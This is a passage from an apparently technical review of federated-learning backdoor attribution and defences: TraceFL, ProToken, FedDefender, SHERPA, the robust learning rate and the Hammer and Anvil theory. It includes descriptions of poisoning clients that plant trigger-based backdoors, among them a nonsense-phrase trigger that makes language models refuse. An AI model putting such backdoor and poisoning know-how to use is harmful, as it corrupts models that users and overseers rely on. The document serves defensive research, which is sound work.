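This difference measures only what the client's own update added. In one setting, it averaged at least 3.3 per round for responsible clients and stayed within 1.2 of zero for honest ones. *FedAttr* adds up the differences over all rounds and divides by the square root of the number of rounds, so a small but consistent signal grows while random noise doesn't. The error-free results on IID data described earlier depend on this correction.

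A server investigating a backdoor could do the same with the loss on a trojaned sandal, comparing the global model's loss with and without one client's update. The gradient score from earlier is a first-order approximation of this difference. But the difference would be small for an attacker who is maintaining an almost perfect backdoor, so subtraction wouldn't reveal that attacker's contribution, just as the change-point method misses its later attacks.

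*FedAttr* also works with secure aggregation. The server collects summed updates from several random groups that include a given client and several that don't. It then subtracts the average sum for the groups without the client from the average sum for the groups with it. The other clients' updates cancel on average, which leaves a noisy estimate of that client's update.

*FedAttr* doesn't protect clients' privacy from a server that keeps all the group sums. In the main experiment, the server obtained 100 sums per round from ten clients, which would normally be enough to solve for all ten updates exactly. The paper's privacy analysis covers only what the owner of the watermarked text could learn from the estimates, which are all the owner receives.

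### Following a prediction through the neurons

Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2025), in *TraceFL*, divide a single prediction among the clients by way of the neurons that produced it. A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes the total through an activation function. TraceFL works in four steps:

1. Run the input through the global model and record which neurons are active.
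2. Calculate how much the prediction would change if each active neuron's output changed slightly. This is the gradient $c_j$ for neuron $j$.
3. Split each neuron's total among the clients. Under FedAvg, the neuron's weights are an average of the clients' weights, so this split is exact before the activation function.
4. Add up each client's contributions over all the neurons, giving more importance to later layers, and convert the totals into shares that add up to 1.

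Before that final conversion, client $k$'s total is

$$T_k = q_k \sum_j b_j \, c_j \, (w_j^k \cdot z_j)$$

where $q_k$ is the client's share of the data in the round, $b_j$ is the importance of the neuron's layer, $w_j^k$ are the neuron's weights in the client's local model, and $z_j$ are the neuron's inputs in the global model. The inputs have to come from the global model because each layer there receives the combined output of all the clients.

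The formula uses the clients' full weights, including everything they inherited. Writing $w_j^k = w_j + \Delta_j^k$, where $w_j$ are the weights at the start of the round, gives

$$T_k = q_k \Big[ \sum_j b_j c_j \, (w_j \cdot z_j) + \sum_j b_j c_j \, (\Delta_j^k \cdot z_j) \Big]$$

The first sum is the same for every client, so only the second sum affects the ranking if all clients hold equal amounts of data. For active ReLU neurons, $c_j z_j$ is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the neuron's weights. If every layer had the same importance, the second sum would be the dot product of a gradient and the client's update. This is essentially the gradient score for a single round, except that it uses the model's output instead of the loss and takes the gradient after aggregation instead of before.

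Tracing has a problem when clients hold unequal amounts of data. Suppose the global model already has a backdoor, and one neuron with a gradient of 1 favours "sneaker". For a trojaned sandal image, the neuron's total is 1.00 at the start of the round. The table shows its total with each client's local weights, and the clients' contributions under two divisions of the data.

| Client | Neuron's total | Contribution, equal data | Contribution, A holds half the data |
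|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | 0.95 | 0.317 | 0.475 |
| Honest B | 0.90 | 0.300 | 0.225 |
| Malicious | 1.30 | 0.433 | 0.325 |

If the clients hold equal amounts of data, the malicious client ranks first. If client A holds half the data and the others hold a quarter each, A ranks first, even though its update weakened the backdoor. Almost all of A's contribution is inherited from the global model. Using the clients' updates instead of their full weights would give −0.025 for each honest client and +0.075 for the malicious one, which ranks them correctly.

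TraceFL converts the totals into shares with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each total and divides by the sum of the results. If the clients have equal data, any amount common to all their totals cancels out. But a share can't be zero or negative, so A would still get 32% of the responsibility for a backdoor it had weakened. TraceFL also ranks a client first even when no client in the round is malicious. If the attacker planted the backdoor in round 40 and the server examines only round 80, TraceFL will attribute the backdoor to whichever participant in round 80 has the highest total.

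### What TraceFL's accuracy measures

Gill and colleagues report that TraceFL identified the responsible client for 99% of correct predictions. They tested it on six image and text datasets, with ten clients in most rounds and data that differed strongly between clients. It was still accurate with 1,000 clients, and when they added noise to the model to protect privacy. An investigation took 3.7 seconds on average.

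However, an answer counted as correct if the top-ranked client had training data with the predicted label. If four of the ten clients had such data, a random guess would be right 40% of the time. If the model labelled a sandal image containing the backdoor trigger as "sneaker", naming an honest client with sneaker images would count as correct.

In a second, more demanding set of experiments, one client out of ten had relabelled all its examples of one class as another, and TraceFL had to identify that client from the resulting mistakes. It succeeded in 99.3% of cases on average over 18 settings. Naming an honest client with many correctly labelled examples would have been wrong, so the result suggests that TraceFL can tell such a client from a faulty one.

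But the faulty client used no trigger. It trained the model to misclassify ordinary images, so training by honest clients with correctly labelled examples of the same class worked against it. Gill and colleagues did not test TraceFL on triggered inputs. The faulty client also took part in the round under investigation, so the experiments don't show whether the method can trace a mistake to a client that has left.

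### A successor tested on triggered prompts

*ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to language models, which generate an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Tracking every neuron for every token would take too much computation, so ProToken uses only two layers from each of the last few blocks of the network, where task-specific knowledge tends to be concentrated.

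For each token, ProToken calculates what each chosen layer would have produced with one client's weights and the layer's input from the global model. It multiplies this output by the gradient of the token's score and sums the results over layers and tokens. It then uses softmax to convert the clients' totals into shares.

Unlike TraceFL's tests, the experiments used a backdoor. Two of the six clients trained on prompts that contained a nonsense phrase and were paired with a fixed refusal to answer. Gill and colleagues used the backdoor only so that they would know which clients were responsible, since a language model's ordinary answers could come from its original training instead of any client. They tested four small models, with 270 million to 1 billion parameters, on medical, financial, mathematical and coding questions.

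When the backdoor had worked, ProToken attributed the answer to one of the two malicious clients 98.6% of the time on average. Individual results ranged from 40% to 100%, and the lowest came in the first rounds, before the models had learned the backdoor properly. In a larger test with 55 clients, 25 of them malicious, accuracy stayed above 92%.

Naming any malicious client counted as correct, so a random guess would be right about 33% of the time in the smaller test and 45% in the larger one. ProToken did much better. Gradient weighting was essential. When Gill and colleagues tested layers one at a time, average accuracy was 66.3% with it and 35.7% without it. They regard the lower figure as a meaningful signal, but it is barely above a random guess.

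They also emphasise how clearly the shares separate malicious clients from honest ones. Softmax exaggerates this separation. Suppose one of two clients leads by 0.25 on each of 20 tokens. Its total lead is 5, which softmax turns into shares of 99.3% and 0.7%. A longer answer with the same evidence per token would make the result look even more certain. The shares are therefore useful for ranking clients but don't measure what part of the backdoor each one caused.

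These experiments don't test inheritance either. In the smaller one, both malicious clients took part in every round. In the larger one, the server picked ten clients at random each round, so only about one round in a thousand would have had no malicious client. A more informative test would let the attackers leave and then use ProToken to trace an answer from a later model.

### Comparing clients' models during training

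Neuron activity can also reveal unusual clients before anyone has found a triggered input. *FedDefender* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) runs randomly generated inputs through every client's model and records which neurons are active. For each input, it marks the client whose pattern differs most from the others. If one client is marked on 60 of 100 inputs and the threshold is 50%, the server leaves that client out of the average. Clients below the threshold can stay, but the more often they were marked, the less weight the server gives them.

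FedDefender reduced the attack success rate to about 10% on handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST, with 20 and 30 clients. Both datasets have ten classes, so a model with no backdoor would also score about 10% if the count included images that already belonged to the target class. In that case, the defence may have removed almost all of the backdoor. But the test had only one attacker per round, which claimed to have 20 times as much data as it really had. Without that exaggeration, the attack failed even without a defence.

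Gill and colleagues left testing FedDefender with several attackers and with non-IID data to future work. The TraceFL experiments give some reason for concern about non-IID data, because they included FedDebug, the earlier method that FedDefender adapts. With the most uneven data, FedDebug found the faulty client in 0%, 0%, 20% and 14% of cases on the four image datasets. The average of 8.5% is slightly worse than picking one of the ten clients at random. The faulty clients had relabelled their data instead of adding a trigger, but FedDebug likely failed because honest clients' neurons also differ when their data do, and this would affect a search for backdoors too.

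*SHERPA*, by Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues, compares which parts of an input matter to each client's model. It uses SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value, to score pixels rather than clients. For each class, SHAP produces a map of which pixels make the model more or less likely to choose that class. The server makes these maps from the same small set of sample inputs for every client, or from blank inputs if it has no suitable data.

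SHERPA then groups the maps with HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that FLForensics also uses. Honest clients' maps for "sneaker" should end up in one cluster and their maps for "sandal" in another. If a client has swapped the two labels, its map for "sneaker" will look like the others' maps for "sandal" and end up in their cluster. The server adds a point to a client's suspicion score for each of its maps in a cluster with mixed labels, so honest clients can receive points too. It removes clients with high scores and reduces the weight of the rest.

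The published algorithm removes every client whose score is at or above the average, so it would remove at least one client in every round, and all of them if their scores were equal. In the accompanying description, the server removes only clients whose scores exceed the average, so it would remove no one if the scores were equal. It would still remove at least one client whenever the scores differed, whether or not there was an attack.

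Sandeepa and colleagues report detecting up to 98% of malicious clients, even when 80% of all clients were malicious. The attacks they define change labels at random or to a chosen target, without adding a trigger. These attacks change how a model processes ordinary inputs, which the maps show. A backdoor changes the model's output only when the trigger is present, so the maps for ordinary sandals might look normal. The server would probably need an input containing the trigger to produce a map that highlights the plus sign.

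### What each method needs and returns

| Method | Caught input | Individual models or updates | Stored history | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Yes | Not for tracing | Global models and attendance | Accused clients |
| TraceFL | Yes | Yes | Only the round examined | Ranked shares |
| ProToken | Yes, with the answer | Yes | Only the round examined | Ranked shares |
| FedDefender | No | Yes | None | Removal or reduced weight |
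| SHERPA | No | Yes | Suspicion scores | Removal or reduced weight |
| *FedAttr* | No, but a watermark detector | Only sums over groups | Global models and estimated updates | Accused clients |

Zeng and colleagues assume that the server stores all updates, but only repairing the model requires them. Tracing needs just the global model and list of participants from each round. This takes far less storage than FLForensics, and it works with secure aggregation as long as the server knows who took part. However, the only evidence against a client is that it took part.

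TraceFL, by contrast, examines what each client sent, but only in one round. The server could combine the two approaches by using the change-point method to find likely attack rounds and then applying TraceFL to the clients in those rounds, preferably using their updates instead of full weights. This would help when every client takes part in every round, but the server would have to store the clients' individual models, and attacks on an already poisoned model would still be hard to find.

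Few studies compare these methods with FLForensics. *FedAttr* tested FLForensics independently, but on watermarks instead of backdoors. The original version flagged no clients, because its clustering doesn't work with only ten clients. A version with a different clustering algorithm found between 33% and 100% of the responsible clients and wrongly flagged 19% to 24% of the others. FLForensics was designed for clients that try to cause a specific misclassification, so these results are weak evidence of how it would compare with the other methods on a triggered input.

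## Does attribution explain why a defence works?

The methods described so far trace backdoors that worked, but Ozdayi and colleagues also used attribution to explain why a backdoor failed. They argue that the robust learning rate (RLR), which reverses the server's step where too few clients agree, works because it lets honest clients' influence outweigh that of malicious clients. RLR stopped most of the backdoors they tried, but their explanation is much harder to establish, because a measurement can track a backdoor closely without measuring its cause.

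### How well RLR works

The table gives their main results in per cent. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the attackers wanted the model to classify dogs with a plus sign as horses. In the last row, four of the 40 clients each planted one part of the plus sign.

| Data and trigger | ASR: no attack | ASR: FedAvg | ASR: RLR | Accuracy: FedAvg | Accuracy: RLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandals, IID | 1 | 100 | 0 | 93.4 | 92.9 |
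| Digits, non-IID | 21.1 | 99.3 | 3.4 | 98.5 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10, whole | 6.6 | 88.6 | 9.0 | 79.4 | 77.5 |
| CIFAR-10, distributed | 6.3 | 61.7 | 8.5 | 76.6 | 71.8 |

Counting votes alone doesn't produce these results. Ozdayi and colleagues also tested sign aggregation, in which the server moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction that most clients' updates would move it. With this method, the ASR was 100% on the sandals and 99.8% on the digits.

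Other groups agree more about RLR's effect on backdoors than about its effect on accuracy. Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues, in *Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection*, also measured an ASR of 0% on the sandals. In their CIFAR-10 tests, RLR cut the ASR from 91.0% to 3.6%, but accuracy fell from 79.5% to 54.1%. *RAB²-DEF* (2024) reports an ASR of about 1% for RLR on CIFAR-10 and an accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 83.6% without an attack. That attack may have been easy to stop, since limiting the length of updates alone held the ASR to 8%.

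The threshold probably explains some of the disagreement. Wilkerson and colleagues used ten clients and a threshold of 4 in the test where accuracy collapsed, so seven clients had to agree. Ozdayi and colleagues used 40 clients and a threshold of 8 on CIFAR-10, so only 24 had to agree. When Wilkerson and colleagues used 40 clients and a threshold of 8 against a distributed trigger, accuracy fell by only 7 points.

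### The case for honest influence

RLR reverses malicious updates to weights that matter to the backdoor but hardly at all to the main task, because honest clients' updates to those weights have no common direction. It leaves most honest learning alone because most clients agree on the direction of updates to weights that matter to the main task. Honest influence on triggered inputs should therefore exceed malicious influence with RLR and fall below it without RLR, as it did in the net-influence curves.

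The voting part of this account has passed a fairly demanding test. On the non-IID digits, Wilkerson and colleagues kept the threshold at 7 while they raised the malicious share from 10% to 30%. At 30%, a round of 33 clients includes about ten malicious ones, enough to pass the threshold on their own if the honest votes cancel out. The ASR rose from 0.16% to 99.89%. Ozdayi and colleagues used a threshold of 22 for the same malicious share, and the ASR was 0.8%.

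They also tried an attacker who reverses the sign of its own training loss, which should succeed if RLR simply multiplied malicious clients' updates by −1. The ASR was only 0.7% on the sandals and 3% on the digits. The reversed loss produced such large updates that the server had to limit their length, which may also have affected the result. Still, the result fits their point that RLR doesn't find the malicious clients and negate their updates.

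These results support the idea that RLR depends on who can win the vote on a weight. Ozdayi and colleagues go further and write that positive net influence causes the backdoor loss to rise and so prevents the backdoor. The version published at AAAI has the same wording. They base this causal claim on two attribution experiments, one on weights and one on pixels.

### Two hand-picked pictures

The pixel experiment used Gradient SHAP, which estimates how much each pixel of a picture $x$ contributed to a model's score $f$ for some class. It compares the picture with reference pictures $x'$ and gives pixel $i$ the score

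$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)\right]$$

where $a$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the average runs over values of $a$ and over the reference pictures. A pixel scores highly if it differs from the reference and if changing it would change the model's output.

Ozdayi and colleagues made these maps for one trojaned sandal and one trojaned digit. In the unattacked model, the important pixels were on or around the object. In the attacked model without a defence, they moved to the plus sign, almost completely for the sandal. With RLR, they moved back to the object "to some extent", and the model correctly classified the sandal with 100% confidence and the 1 with 91.2% confidence.

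The study concludes that RLR stops the model from focusing on the trigger, but it only uses pictures that the RLR model classified correctly and the FedAvg model didn't. The pixel scores for a class add up to the difference between the model's score for that class on the picture and its average score on the references, so when the answer changes, the map of pixel scores has to change too. Any defence that corrected the answer could have produced similar maps, whatever its mechanism.

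The formula also tends to produce maps that look sensible. If the reference picture is black, every black background pixel has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and scores zero. Only the object and the plus sign can have nonzero scores, so a map with little weight on the plus sign will highlight the object almost automatically.

Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated a related problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). When they replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, some kinds of map hardly changed. The same check would take little compute here. The experiment would be more informative if it also measured the share of importance that falls on the plus sign across all trojaned sandals, including any on which RLR failed.

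### Why net influence follows the loss

The weight experiment has a similar circularity. It selects the weights to which the triggered answer is most sensitive, then sorts them by whether their movement made that answer more likely. Such a score should usually rise with the backdoor loss whatever the cause, so it does little to explain why the loss rose.

Three servers could stop the same backdoor in different ways. One uses RLR, another knows which clients are malicious and ignores them, and a third secretly trains the global model on correctly labelled trojaned sandals. In all three cases, the loss for "sneaker" on triggered inputs would be higher than under FedAvg, and net influence should be higher too, so we can't tell from the curve which server used which method.

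If net influence were the cause, changing it and nothing else would change the ASR. Ozdayi and colleagues instead switched RLR on or off, which changed the direction of many steps, the speed of training and the model that clients started from in the next round. Net influence and backdoor loss both depend on these changes, so they would move together even if neither affected the other.

The loose correlation described earlier is not enough to establish whether attribution explains why a defence works. Even a tight correlation might only mean that net influence is another measure of the loss.

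Tests of other attribution methods also give reason for caution. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu and colleagues examined a standard method for estimating the effect of removing a training example. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, by Hase and colleagues in 2023, is closer to the question about RLR. They used a tracing method to find the layers of a language model that seemed to store a fact, then tried to change the fact by editing different layers. The tracing results barely predicted which edits would work. By analogy, the weights that look most important to "sneaker" may not be the ones on which RLR has to reverse the server's step.

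### A backdoor that came back

Ozdayi and colleagues also tried training without RLR and switching it on once the model had nearly converged. On the sandals, they switched it on in round 41, when the ASR was 100%. By round 124 the ASR had fallen to 0%, and accuracy was 93.1%.

On the digits, the ASR fell from 99% to 2% with the usual threshold of 7, but climbed back to 45% by round 500. With a threshold of 8, it ended at 1.4%.

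If the influence account is right, the honest clients must have come to outweigh the malicious ones and then stopped doing so, although the server used the same rule throughout. This could happen because once the model has forgotten the backdoor, its loss on triggered inputs is high. Malicious training then produces large updates again, while honest updates stay small because the model has nearly converged. But Ozdayi and colleagues don't report net influence for this run, which would have tested their account better than the four runs they plotted.

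Chance may also have played a part. If the server picks 33 clients and 10% of all clients are malicious, about 4% of rounds will include at least seven malicious clients. Those seven can pass a threshold of 7 if the honest votes cancel out. With 33 votes, the total is always odd unless a client leaves the weight unchanged, so a threshold of 8 effectively requires a total of 9. Only about 0.4% of rounds include nine or more malicious clients. This could explain why such a small change in the threshold mattered so much, but not why a threshold of 7 was enough when RLR ran from the start.

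### More attackers and stricter thresholds

Ozdayi and colleagues raised the threshold as they added malicious clients. All figures except the thresholds are percentages.

| Malicious share | Sandals: threshold | Sandals: ASR | Sandals: accuracy | Digits: threshold | Digits: ASR | Digits: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 0 | 89.6 | 17 | 4.3 | 90.7 |
| 30 | 16 | 0 | 86.6 | 22 | 0.8 | 87.9 |
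| 40 | 20 | 0 | 82.5 | 27 | 0.1 | 77.5 |

Accuracy under FedAvg barely changed, so the losses come from RLR. On the digits, the backdoor became weaker when the number of attackers doubled, which looks odd because more attackers should have more influence. Ozdayi and colleagues suggest that they may have set the higher thresholds too cautiously.

With 33 clients, a threshold of 27 means that at least 30 must agree. Such a strict rule must also reverse a lot of ordinary learning, and on the digits it was used only for the last 50 rounds. The experiment changed the number of attackers and the threshold together, so its results can't separate their effects on the balance of influence.

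### Figures that may be errors

Two entries in the appendix are hard to reconcile with the rest. With a copyright logo as the trigger on IID data, RLR without clipping or noise has an ASR of 98.7%, slightly above the 98% under plain FedAvg. In the other 15 RLR runs with that trigger, the ASR is between 0% and 9.2%, and adding a tiny amount of noise brings it to 0%. The 98.7% could be a misprint, or the defence could really have failed in that run. On the non-IID digits with a plus sign, one RLR run has an ASR of 28.4% while all the others have 0%. The code is public, so repeating the runs could settle both cases.

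The panel for the square trigger on non-IID digits repeats the IID sandal figures with only the clipping limits changed, so it provides no independent evidence about that trigger on digits.

The conflicting figures for the unattacked digit model, 21.1% in the main results and 0% in the appendix, affect the explanation more directly. The AAAI version also has 21.1%, but it has no appendix, so it doesn't resolve the conflict. If 21.1% is right, the RLR model made the "1 to 7" mistake less often (3.4%) than a model trained entirely by honest clients, so RLR did more than cancel the malicious influence. If 0% is right, RLR cancelled nearly all of that influence.

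### Slower learning or general disturbance

RLR slows convergence, as Ozdayi and colleagues acknowledge, so it might only delay the backdoor until training ends. The server's step size alone can have a large effect. *BackFed* shows that, under FedAvg, a smaller step makes the model learn a backdoor more slowly and forget it more slowly once the attackers leave.

Slow learning may explain part of the CIFAR-10 result, where Wilkerson and colleagues' model lost 25 points of accuracy. It can't explain the sandal result when the defence was switched on late, because the model had already learned the backdoor completely and then lost it within 83 rounds without losing accuracy.

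A backdoor may also be fragile, so that reversing enough steps disturbs it regardless of whose influence the server reverses. Some results without RLR suggest this. When the server took the median update for each weight, limited the length of updates and added strong noise, the ASR for the plus sign on the sandals fell to 10.5%, and accuracy fell to 85.8%. The server reversed no steps in that run, so a backdoor can weaken without the mechanism that the influence account describes.

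RLR may itself disturb the model in ways that have little to do with malicious clients. In *BackFed*'s test of a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, the ASR with RLR averaged 11.3% over the last 30 rounds of the attack, against 58.2% with FedAvg. But it peaked at 100%, compared with 70.5% for FedAvg, and was above 50% for 97 rounds after the attackers had left, when they were no longer sending updates. Perhaps RLR's reversal of honest updates brought the backdoor back, or perhaps the model became unstable and gave the target label to almost every input, but the ASR alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

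*BackFed* tested triggers that attackers optimise against the current model. On handwritten characters, RLR reduced the ASR of one such attack from 60.1% to 0.2%, but that of another only from 97.6% to 73.9%. The paper offers another explanation for RLR's effect, hypothesising that reversing malicious updates breaks the link between the target class and the features that the trigger exploits, which makes the model harder to fool in general. This is untested. The explanation could matter on CIFAR-10, where an optimised trigger worked on up to 60% of inputs before any client had trained on it. With RLR, the ASR of the stronger attack was 60.8%, so RLR may have removed most of what the malicious clients added and left the existing weakness.

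### Why the size of the push matters

Combining RLR with sign aggregation keeps the same rule for votes and reversals but makes every step the same size, so a client's large change to a weight counts no more than a small one. Across all the settings that Ozdayi and colleagues tried on the sandals, the lowest ASR for each trigger was 92.1% for the plus sign, 47.7% for the copyright logo, 8.5% for the Apple logo and 4.9% for the square.

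The earlier example suggests why this combination can fail. Nine honest clients vote at random, one malicious client always votes up, and the threshold is 4. Under sign aggregation, the weight rises by 0.25 steps per round on average. RLR reduces this to 0.08, so the weight still drifts towards the backdoor.

FedAvg keeps the sizes. Let each honest client change the weight by $h$ in a random direction and the malicious client raise it by $a$. With RLR, the average movement per round is

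$$\frac{0.98\,h - 0.31\,a}{10}$$

The weight falls only if $a$ is more than about three times $h$, and it falls faster when $a$ is larger. The size of $a$ therefore matters, as well as whether the vote is won or lost.

### Distance instead of influence

A rival theory puts the size of the difference between updates at the centre. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, a preprint from September 2025, classify backdoor attacks by the distance

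$$\delta = \left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}\big[\bar{\Delta}_{\text{hon}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\bar{\Delta}_{\text{mal}}\big] \right\rVert_2$$

where $\bar{\Delta}_{\text{hon}}$ and $\bar{\Delta}_{\text{mal}}$ are the average honest and malicious updates in a round. If these averages are expected to be (1, 0) and (4, 4), for example, $\delta$ is 5. No triggered input is needed to define it.

Their first proposition is that the "anvil" defences, which filter unusual updates or limit their effect, work better as $\delta$ grows. From this they derive two values for each defence: $\delta_1$, above which it stops every backdoor, and a lower value, below which a malicious update gets through.

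The "hammer" is a defence that removes a backdoor from the finished or aggregated model, for instance by training the model further on a small clean dataset. The second proposition is that a smaller $\delta$ leaves the cleaned model closer to one trained only on clean data. Each removal method should therefore have a value $\delta_2$ below which it removes every backdoor, and a higher value above which it fails.

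Suppose a filter stops every attack with $\delta$ above 6 and a removal method handles everything below 4. Attacks with $\delta$ between 4 and 6 can still succeed. If a better removal method works up to 7, no gap remains. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some combination of filter and removal method closes the gap, meaning $\delta_2 \ge \delta_1$, where $\delta_1$ is the filter's threshold and $\delta_2$ is the removal method's upper limit.

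The propositions are plausible generalisations, but the arguments for them aren't proofs. A rule that limits each client's effect still allows some of it. Showing that the rule is better than no defence against large deviations doesn't prove that it stops every backdoor above some distance.

Fenaux and colleagues ran their experiments on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious, and an attacker who knew the defence and all the honest updates. These attacks defeated every single-method defence they tested, but they didn't test RLR. They then added a removal step, which trained the model on 2,000 clean images, and recorded how many malicious clients it took to break each combination.

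| Filter | Malicious clients needed alone | With removal | ASR with removal | Accuracy with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

The first three combinations held, including on non-IID data and handwritten digits. This is good evidence that the two kinds of defence can complement each other, but weaker evidence for the conjecture, since an ASR of 35.5% means over a third of triggered inputs still got the attacker's answer.

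The last row shows that pairing the two kinds isn't sufficient. The theory fits this result if we assume that a gap remains between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$. Checking that assumption would require measuring $\delta$ for each attack and finding the two limits. Fenaux and colleagues changed the defences but report only the ASR, the accuracy and the number of malicious clients, so they didn't measure the supposed cause. Ozdayi and colleagues did measure a supposed cause, but they didn't manipulate it separately.

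Distance and influence are also related mathematically. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss on a triggered input, the difference between the average honest and malicious clients' first-order effects on that loss satisfies

$$\left|\, g \cdot \big(\mathbb{E}[\bar{\Delta}_{\text{hon}}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar{\Delta}_{\text{mal}}]\big) \right| \le \lVert g \rVert\, \delta$$

A small distance between the two sides' updates therefore limits how differently they can affect the model in one round. A large distance allows a large difference in effect but doesn't guarantee one. For example, if the difference between the updates is (3, 4), the distance is 5. Their effects differ by 3 when the gradient is (1, 0), but don't differ at all when it is (0.8, −0.6).

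RLR doesn't fit neatly into either of Fenaux and colleagues' groups. Like a filter, it changes how the server combines updates, and the calculation above suggests it works better against a larger malicious push. But with the sandals it also removed a backdoor the model had already learned, without using any clean data.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A simulation can separately calculate the honest part $h$ and the malicious part $a$ of the average update to each weight. When the vote on a weight is close, FedAvg moves it by $h + a$ and RLR moves it by $-h - a$. Testing $-h + a$ and $h - a$ separately would show which reversal matters to the defence.

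| Step where the vote is close | What changes from FedAvg |
|---|---|
| $h - a$ | The server reverses only the malicious part |
| $-h + a$ | The server reverses only the honest part |
| $h$ | The server leaves out the malicious part |
| $0$ | The server doesn't move the weight |

If RLR works by reversing the malicious contribution, $h - a$ should stop the backdoor and preserve accuracy better than RLR does. If any disturbance is enough, $-h + a$ should also stop it. If leaving these weights unchanged works just as well, preventing a backdoor doesn't require reversal, although removing an existing one still might.

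Reversing the steps of randomly chosen weights would test whether the votes matter, but reversing a random share $r$ of the steps also multiplies average progress by $1 - 2r$. At 25%, the model learns at half speed, and above 50% it moves backwards on average. A fair test would adjust $r$ so that clean accuracy rises as slowly as it does with RLR, and would add a FedAvg run with a smaller step that slows learning by the same amount. If all three prevented the backdoor, slower learning would be enough to explain the result. If only RLR and random reversal did, the disturbance caused by reversing steps would be the better explanation. If only RLR did, the choice of weights must matter. *FLAIN* (2024) offers another comparison because it chooses which updates to flip by how little the neurons respond, without counting votes.

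Two runs would test whether RLR works through the 100 weights that Ozdayi and colleagues ranked as most important to "sneaker". One would apply RLR only to those weights, and the other only to the remaining weights. If only the second run stopped the backdoor, the ranked weights would be sensitive to the backdoor but not the ones through which RLR works.

To compare influence with distance, an experimenter could keep $\delta$ fixed and vary how much of the difference between honest and malicious updates lies along the gradient of the triggered loss. The influence account predicts that the ASR under RLR will change, while the distance account predicts that it will stay about the same. The late switch-on with the digits would be a good further test of whichever account is supported. A measure that captures the cause should start to shift against the honest clients before the backdoor returns,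 while the ASR is still near 2%.
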